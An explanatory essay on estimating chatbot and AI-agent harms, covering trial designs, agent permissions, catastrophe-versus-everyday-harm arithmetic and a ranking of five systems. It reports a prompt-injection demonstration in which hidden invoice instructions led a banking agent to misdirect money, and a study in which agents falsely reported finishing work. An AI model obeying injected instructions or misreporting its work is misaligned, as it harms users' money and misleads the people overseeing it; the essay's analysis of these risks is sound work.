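Counting lawsuits can't show how often chatbots hurt people. Most families never see the conversations or hire a lawyer, and nobody sues because a chatbot talked them out of suicide. Counting deaths among users can't show it either. If ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users died by suicide at roughly the world average of 9 per 100,000 people a year, there would be about 108,000 suicides among them each year even if the chatbot had no effect. If the chatbot raised or lowered that number by 1%, the difference would be about 1,080 deaths a year, which is far more than the lawsuits describe, but nobody would notice it in the total.

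A company could learn more from a model update by giving it to a random half of its users first and, with their consent, comparing medical records for the two halves. By the formula used for the biology trials, detecting a 10% difference in suicide deaths over a year would take about 18 million people in each half. Detecting a 1% difference would take about 1.8 billion in each half, more than use ChatGPT. Researchers would therefore have to measure something more common, such as emergency hospital visits. They would also need to stop the comparison early if one version was clearly worse.

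If users of the version with stronger safeguards had fewer emergencies, the chatbot's design would be causing some of the harm. If a large enough trial found no difference, the families might still be right about their own cases, but the total harm from that part of the design would probably be small.

### What to hand to a shopping assistant or a personal agent

Shopping assistants mostly put money at risk. CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* reports that users of Walmart's assistant, Sparky, fill baskets almost 40% larger than people who browse normally. Lindsay Owens, a consumer protection expert, worries that some assistants work for the shop and not the customer. The figure fits her suspicion but doesn't prove it, because people with long shopping lists may be more likely to ask for help. Walmart could test whether Sparky causes the difference by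 offering it to a random half of its customers and comparing how much each half buys and returns.

Personal agents can access much more than a user's online shopping. Specialists in late 2026 mostly agree that people can let an agent research products, compare prices and keep track of routine chores. They also agree that somebody should watch what it does with money, but disagree about whether it should have access to money or private messages at all.

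Hed Kovetz, a cybersecurity expert, told CBS News that he doesn't trust any commercial agent with his email, bank details or health records. CNA's *What's an AI agent and should you let it pay your bills?* reports that three Singapore government agencies gave similar advice in November. They told people to keep agents out of banking, government and healthcare accounts, never to give them passwords or one-time codes, and to keep control of important actions.

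Others would allow agents more freedom. Matt Fredrikson, who founded an AI security company, gives his own agents a fair amount of autonomy but watches them closely. T.J. Marlin, who runs another technology company, told Scripps News that an AI that handles money needs clear limits, a way to stop it and a record of what it did. Chris Franco, who runs a marketing firm and isn't a security specialist, lets agents search his inbox for receipts. In ten minutes, one found subscriptions he wasn't using, a job he thinks would have taken him hours.

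Franco and Kovetz disagree partly because Franco is describing what an agent usually does for him, while Kovetz is thinking about what an attacker or a serious mistake could do. Both can be right about the same agent, but Kovetz's caution is more convincing for email than for most other permissions. Many websites let people reset a password through an emailed link, so an agent that can read an inbox may be able to get into accounts its owner never meant to share. Withholding the bank password from the agent therefore gives less protection than it seems, unless the bank also requires a check on a separate device.

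Fraud is a real risk even with a fairly good agent. Heng Chuansong, a researcher at the security company Cloudsine, told CNA that his team had given an agent in a simulated bank an invoice containing hidden instructions. The agent wasn't considered especially vulnerable to prompt injection, but it still sent the money to the wrong place. One demonstration can't establish a failure rate, but it is a good reason to approve payments to new recipients personally.

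The owner may also have to cover the loss. Douglas Wood, a lawyer, told CBS News that a person who gives an agent their card has authorised it to spend, and wouldn't be entitled to the usual American protection if it overspends. Other lawyers may disagree, but a user can avoid the dispute by giving the agent a prepaid card with a small balance.

Fredrikson suggests asking an agent to explain in plain language how it did a task. This may uncover a misunderstanding, but it is a poor check on a dishonest or confused agent. In Shapira and colleagues' study, agents sometimes reported finishing work they hadn't done. Bank statements and sent emails are better evidence of what an agent did, and people can read them without the special monitoring tools that Fredrikson has.

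### Comparing everyday harm with a catastrophe

People who worry most about everyday products and people who worry most about advanced AI sometimes settle the matter with a sum. Suppose chatbots seriously harm one in every million users each week. This rate is invented. With 1.2 billion weekly users, the yearly total is

1,200,000,000 × 0.000001 × 52 = 62,400 people

Now suppose that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe that harms a billion people, with probability P in a given year. The expected number of people harmed is P × 1,000,000,000. It equals the everyday total when

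P = 62,400 ÷ 1,000,000,000 ≈ 1 in 16,000

If the yearly chance is 1 in 1,000, an average of a million people would be harmed each year, sixteen times the everyday total. At one in a million, the average would be only 1,000, and everyday products would do about sixty times as much harm. The comparison depends just as much on the everyday rate.

| Serious harms per million users a week | People harmed in a year | Yearly chance of catastrophe that equals it |
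| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 624 | About 1 in 1.6 million |
| 0.1 | 6,240 | About 1 in 160,000 |
| 1 | 62,400 | About 1 in 16,000 |
| 10 | 624,000 | About 1 in 1,600 |

Nobody knows either number well. The lawsuits and OpenAI's figures aren't enough to determine which row is closest to the truth. The chance of a catastrophe is even harder to estimate because none has happened, so people rely on arguments and on tests of what models might do. If each number could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, their ratio could be wrong by a factor of 10,000. The calculation can help two people find out what they disagree about, but not which of them is right.

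The sum also doesn't show where to spend money. Suppose £1 million could either prevent 500 everyday harms or lower the yearly chance of a catastrophe by 1 in 10 million, which would prevent 100 expected harms. Spending it on everyday products would prevent more harm that year, even if catastrophe were the larger danger overall. The sum leaves out benefits too, such as the help chatbots give many people with their health. According to CNA, OpenAI has reported that 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT health questions.

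Some people reject such calculations for losses that nobody can reverse. When a product hurts people every week, its maker can find the fault, change the product and compensate the victims. If these repairs halve the harm each year, the product would hurt about 125,000 people over ten years. If the chance of a catastrophe stays at 1 in 16,000 a year, the expected harm over the same ten years is about 624,000 people, five times as many, although the expected harm from the two dangers was equal in the first year. A catastrophe could also destroy the hospitals, courts and governments that people would need to recover from it, which a count of victims leaves out.

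This is a good reason to give irreversible losses more weight than their expected number of victims alone would justify, but probability still matters. If it didn't, anybody could dismiss the claims of real victims by imagining a terrible enough disaster, however unlikely. The case for acting on a catastrophic risk also needs evidence that the risk is real, such as the break-ins of 2026, and a measure that would reduce it.

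### Whether fear of catastrophe distracts from present harms

Some critics argue that talk of catastrophe takes attention away from people AI is hurting now. The Wire Science similarly argues that company leaders sacrifice far less by warning about a hypothetical threat than they would by fixing the harms their products already cause.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of catastrophe distracts the public from AI's present harms. In their survey experiments, some people read news headlines about AI catastrophe, while others read about its present problems or its benefits. Reading about catastrophe made people more worried about it, but they stayed just as worried about harms such as bias and misinformation. People were more concerned about present harms throughout the experiments. The study had 10,800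 participants, according to *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post arguing that people who take one AI risk seriously usually take others seriously too.

The result is strong evidence against the idea that a frightening headline makes readers forget about discrimination or lost jobs. It doesn't address the argument about company leaders. Critics can also reply that legislators have limited time and companies limited safety budgets, so a hearing on extinction may replace one on chatbots for children even if voters care about both. A survey can't detect that kind of displacement. This one also can't show the effect of years of news coverage, because participants answered soon after reading a few headlines.

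The recent lawsuits offer some evidence that institutions can act on concerns about advanced AI without dropping complaints about everyday products. Bernard and Hendrix describe how the state attorneys general complain about both harm to children and agents that commit computer crimes, citing the Hugging Face attack. Iowa brings a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Nine states are too few to show that institutions usually respond this way.

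Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction haven't led to sustained public action, and that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise more concern. If they are right, people who want stricter rules for advanced AI have a practical reason to care about everyday harms.

Researchers could test the argument about institutions by following legislatures and companies over several years and recording how much committee time, enforcement money and safety staff each kind of harm receives. They could then compare places where officials suddenly took up catastrophic risk with similar places where they didn't. A fall in work on present harms in the first group would support the critics. If both kinds of work grew together, the distraction claim would be wrong about institutions as well as about the public.

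### The five reference systems in order

The table ranks the five reference systems from first (most harm or risk) to fifth. Harm to users is the total per year, so it depends on how many people use the product. The rankings are judgements based on the evidence, because nobody has measured all five systems in the same way.

| System | Harm to users | Catastrophic risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search engine showing links | Third: a huge number of people use it and some trust bad pages, but they can see who published each one | Fifth: it finds public pages and can neither explain them nor act on them |
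| Assistant with a fixed company collection | Fourth: it has few users, and staff can correct its documents | Fourth: it may contain a strong model, but its employer knows who uses it and it can't act |
| Chatbot with web search | First: over a billion people use such products, and many bring them illness or distress | Third: it could give an attacker expert help, but filters may block the request and a person has to carry out the plan |
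| Personal agent with email and payments | Second: it can do the most damage to each user, but it probably has far fewer users than chatbots | Second: it can do what a chatbot does and also act, and one flaw could affect many copies at once |
| Frontier model running code inside a laboratory | Fifth: it has no ordinary users, so strangers are more likely to suffer from its mistakes | First: it is the most capable, works for hours and sometimes runs with its safeguards off |

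If the first column showed the danger to each user, the personal agent would come first, because a single mistake can empty an account or reveal private messages. The company assistant would also rank higher if doctors at a hospital used it to check doses. A search engine that put AI summaries above its links would be closer to the chatbot, because many readers would rely on the summary without opening a page.

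Neither column fully covers people who never chose to use a system, such as the families in the Dutch and Australian benefits scandals or the maintainer of a software project that an agent attacks.

The personal agent's place in the second column is the least certain. It belongs above the chatbot if both run on the same strong model, because it has all the chatbot's abilities and more ways to use them. An agent running on a model small enough to fit on a phone would rank below the chatbot. It could still send its owner's money to a criminal, but it would probably be too weak to break into a well-defended network or give an attacker much expert help.
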